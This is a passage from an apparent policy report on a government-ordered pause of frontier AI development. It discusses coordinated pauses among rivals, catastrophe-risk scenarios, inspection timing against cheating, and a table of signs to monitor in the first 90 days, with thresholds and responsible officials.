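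*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. A halt of a few weeks would not set a company back by years, but the company could still fall behind its rivals. To encourage rivals to pause together, the Secretary could send the test for the fault to every frontier developer on the first day, and promise lenient treatment to any that finds the fault, reports it and pauses.

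Joint action with a foreign rival matters more as a stop gets longer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 12-month pause with safety research leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe if only the leading country pauses and 27% if both do. The leading country would lose its lead if it paused alone for 24 months. If both countries pause for that long, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, but only if the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes its work. If each country's danger lasts until its own work is done, the chance is 79%.

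A joint pause also needs faster checks as it goes on, because both sides keep adding chips. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats a year later needs only 8.6 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow by then. The catch-up time falls only to about 10 months in the first six months, so this problem barely affects a 90-day stop.

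### What to watch in the first 90 days

Officials should record each sign for a few weeks before the order if they can, and compare it with the same sign at developers the order does not affect. Otherwise they will repeat the mistake of crediting the June suspension with a shift to Chinese models that had begun in April.

Small monthly counts vary a lot by chance, so it helps to watch them for several months. If the industry normally files four incident reports a month, it will file two or fewer in about 24% of months by chance. The total over three months would fall by half or more by chance only about 5% of the time. Watching more signs also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of five signs has a 5% chance of crossing its level by chance, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. The person in charge should therefore look for an ordinary explanation, such as a rival's long-planned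 launch, before changing the order.

Chip purchases are the hardest sign to follow, since companies' quarterly results may arrive after the stop has ended. The Institute for Progress wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, to keep a registry of AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry and identity checks on buyers. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and proposes sending new chips only to monitored data centres. Until one of these systems exists, Commerce will have to ask the chip makers about purchases.

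Incident reports also have gaps. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July breach.

The levels below are judgements, set just outside the ranges estimated earlier where possible. If a company has stopped voluntarily, its board takes the Secretary's place.

| Sign | Where the data come from | Level that should prompt a change | Who decides, and what they might do |
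|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' releases | CAISI and independent testers | An open-weight model matches the halted one in the dangerous ability | The Secretary: restore access for defenders first, and reconsider any block on deployment |
| Usage | The developer's own records, OpenRouter's weekly counts, reports from hospitals and other critical users | A loss of more than 4 points of market share beyond the trend for two weeks, or any critical service without a working fallback | The Secretary: allow an older model or restricted access |
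| Resignations | Weekly staff figures that the developer gives the auditors | More than 3% of capability researchers leave beyond the usual rate | The developer's board: improve retention pay. The Secretary: widen the permitted safety work |
| Auditors' access | The auditors' daily log | Any refusal that lasts more than a day | The Secretary: impose penalties, and raise the estimated chance that the developer will fight the order |
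| Incident reports | State and federal filings, and auditors' counts of tests run | Reports fall by half over 90 days and testing falls too | CAISI's director: inspect the testing. The Secretary: offer leniency for prompt reports |
| Chip purchases | Chip makers, export licences, company accounts | A rival's orders rise a fifth above its earlier plans | The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security: investigate, and tell the Secretary if the rival's lead estimate needs changing |
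| Court filings | Public court dockets | The developer asks a judge to block the order | The Secretary, with Justice Department lawyers: publish more evidence, bring the hearing forward or narrow the order |
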